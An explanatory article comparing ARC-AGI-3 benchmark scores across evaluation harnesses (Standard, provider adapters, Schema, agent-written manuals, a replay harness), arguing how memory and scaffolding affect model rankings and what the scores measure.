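| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

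With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve, and most of its benefit would have to come from how it handles the visible history of the game. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in several ways, so comparing their scores can't confirm this or rule it out.

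As TNW points out, Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, while the GPT-5.6 score many people compared it with, 7.8%, came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6, and switching to the adapter added another 37. Better memory therefore accounts for a large part of the rise, but the improvement in the model accounts for more.

The results ARC Prize released in December show similar gaps for other models. The Standard scores below and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal's article. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't label the harness, but the score was presumably obtained with the adapter.

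| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. The spread across the three models is 31 points with the Standard harness and less than three with the adapter. All three can evidently work out nearly all of the games when they have their usual memory. The gaps with the Standard harness seem to reflect mainly how well they manage without that memory, which may depend on how good their notes are. Writing good notes is useful, but it is a different skill from working out an unfamiliar rule.

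### Schema: writing the game as a program

A designer can also tell the model how to investigate a game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that has the model work like a physicist. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves.

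For the toy game, the program might begin like this:

```
def step(row, key):
    new = row.copy()
    r = row.index(2)             # find red
    if key == 1:                 # key 1 moves red one cell right
        new[r], new[r + 1] = 0, 2
    return new
```

After one press of key 1, the program predicts 0 2 0 0 5 0, and the harness can compare this with the real frame. If they differ, the model revises the program. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to try out any number of moves without affecting the score, which counts only moves in the real game. The model might guess that red has to reach grey, find in the simulation that this takes three presses from the start, and then make those moves in the real game.

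The method resembles the check in *Hypothesis Search*, which ran written rules on a puzzle's demonstration pairs. A game has no ready-made pairs, so the model has to gather its own evidence by acting, and each new frame tests the program again.

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same games, OpenAI measured the same GPT model at 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings. Schema's 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues, who measured it themselves, used the model's maximum reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. For the Claude run, they used the stronger Fable 5 for the second try. These reruns could only raise the total, and ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how a player does on first meeting a game. Still, a few second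 tries are unlikely to explain much of the 57-point gap between Schema and OpenAI's memory settings.

It is harder to tell which part of Schema produced the gain. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?*, raises the same problem about his own earlier agent. That agent combined a program that models the game, regular simplification of that program and an exact replay of past observations, so its score didn't show which of these mattered. A harness like Schema also gives the model a lasting record of what it has learned, and some of its success may come from that record rather than from the instruction to write programs.

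Results from two simpler harnesses, neither of which depends on a theory of how to play, make this more likely. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

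The strongest models may not need the instruction. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them, without any instruction in ARC Prize's harnesses to do so. Designers had earlier built this method into a scaffold, as they had with the refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2, and in both cases a model later used the method by default.

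### Trying a harness on games its builders hadn't seen

ARC Prize has been wary of specialised harnesses from the start. It released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. It leaves public scores off its official leaderboard and lists results from specialised harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, generally without verifying them.

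An experiment before the launch contributed to this policy. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, giving them access to only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, and the results were extremely uneven. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0% both with and without that harness.

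ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. Its example doesn't quite support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers were working with. As described, the harness helped enormously on one new game and not at all on the other, which is a good reason to test harnesses on many hidden games.

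The launch report also takes the 97.1% as proof that the format in which models received the games wasn't lowering their scores. OpenAI's later experiment suggests otherwise, because a model may read every frame perfectly and still do badly if the harness keeps deleting its reasoning.

The prize competition is a better test of whether harnesses carry over to new games, because ARC Prize uses private games to decide the winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. At an earlier milestone, which Tufa Labs also won, its system ran the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, and the team noted that the model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was allowed to improvise. For comparison, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard in October. The models and game sets differ, but the gap suggests that a system built for ARC-AGI-3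 can help on games its builders have never seen. The result is weaker evidence of how the same system would do on an entirely different kind of problem, because it was built for this kind of game.

### Equal treatment or normal memory

ARC Prize wants its official score to show how a general system handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. It compares the model to a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing and no tools. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. If every company uses its own software, a higher score may be due to the software rather than the model. The Standard harness also makes it possible to read the notes a model carries forward, whereas the reasoning in the adapter is hidden.

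OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. It trained its models to keep their reasoning throughout a task, and its products let them do so. Deleting that reasoning is a choice about how to run the model, and may hurt some models much more than others. The December results fit this argument, since the same restriction seems to lower Gemini 4 Argon's score by almost three times as many points as Claude Fable 5.2's. The common harness treats the models identically, but its scores aren't a plain measure of which model learns new games best.

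The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's side. People tested without a briefing still remember why they pressed the last key, so a test that deletes a model's reasoning after every move doesn't compare their ability to learn. The adapter score is more appropriate for that comparison.

The Standard score is still useful to developers who want to switch between companies' models, because they may well use a plain interface, and GPT-6.2 loses 30 points on it. The leading models' adapter scores are also so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the models. ARC Prize now says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and publishes their results separately, which resolves most of the dispute as long as people don't compare scores across harnesses.

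### Memory, methods and answers

The launch report objects to harnesses because they can contain human intelligence that then counts towards the model's score. This objection applies much more to some aids than to others. They can be usefully sorted by whether someone could have written them without knowing anything about ARC-AGI-3.

| Aid | What it gives the model | Model | Score without (%) | Score with (%) |
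|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two settings | Its own earlier reasoning and a summary of the game so far | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Schema | A method for investigating the game | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 95.35 |
| Manuals from another agent | Notes about how these particular games work | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.33 | 96.42 |
| ARC Prize's replay harness | The winning moves | any or none | – | 100 |

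OpenAI's settings pass easily because they existed for other uses and preserve only what comes from the model's own play. In Chollet's terms, they add nothing to the system's priors about the games, but let the model use experience from moves it has already made.

Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes how an agent running GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote down what it had learned. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the notes, played the same games and scored 96.42%. This shows that one model can pass on useful knowledge to another, and Bedi reasonably presents it as a way for companies to save money. But the score does not show generalisation, because Gemini no longer had to discover how the games worked, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Although a model wrote the notes, they do the same job as a list of transformations that a person has drawn up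 from the test puzzles.

Schema is harder to classify. Its instructions describe a general scientific method and don't mention buckets or paint. But the method depends on a program being able to capture the game's mechanism, which is certain in ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize wrote every game in Python. The games also wait for the player and keep to fixed rules, so they are well suited to planning by simulation, as office work and negotiations rarely are. Schema therefore gives the model some information about the kind of test it faces, though far less than the manuals do, and the model still has to work out each game's rules.

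Even a general agent kit can end up containing knowledge of the test if its developers keep adjusting it while watching its score. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and presents AVO as a general-purpose design. It may be one, but a single benchmark can't establish that. ARC Prize considers it impossible to ensure that designers haven't used the public games in their work. A strong result on the semi-private games would be more convincing, and one on an unrelated task, with the kit unchanged, would be more convincing still.

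Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses can remove what a model learned before the test. If a company trained a model on thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, it would bring that practice to both harnesses. ARC Prize's main protection is that the hidden games differ from the public ones, and how much that helps depends on how many kinds of game the company included in training.
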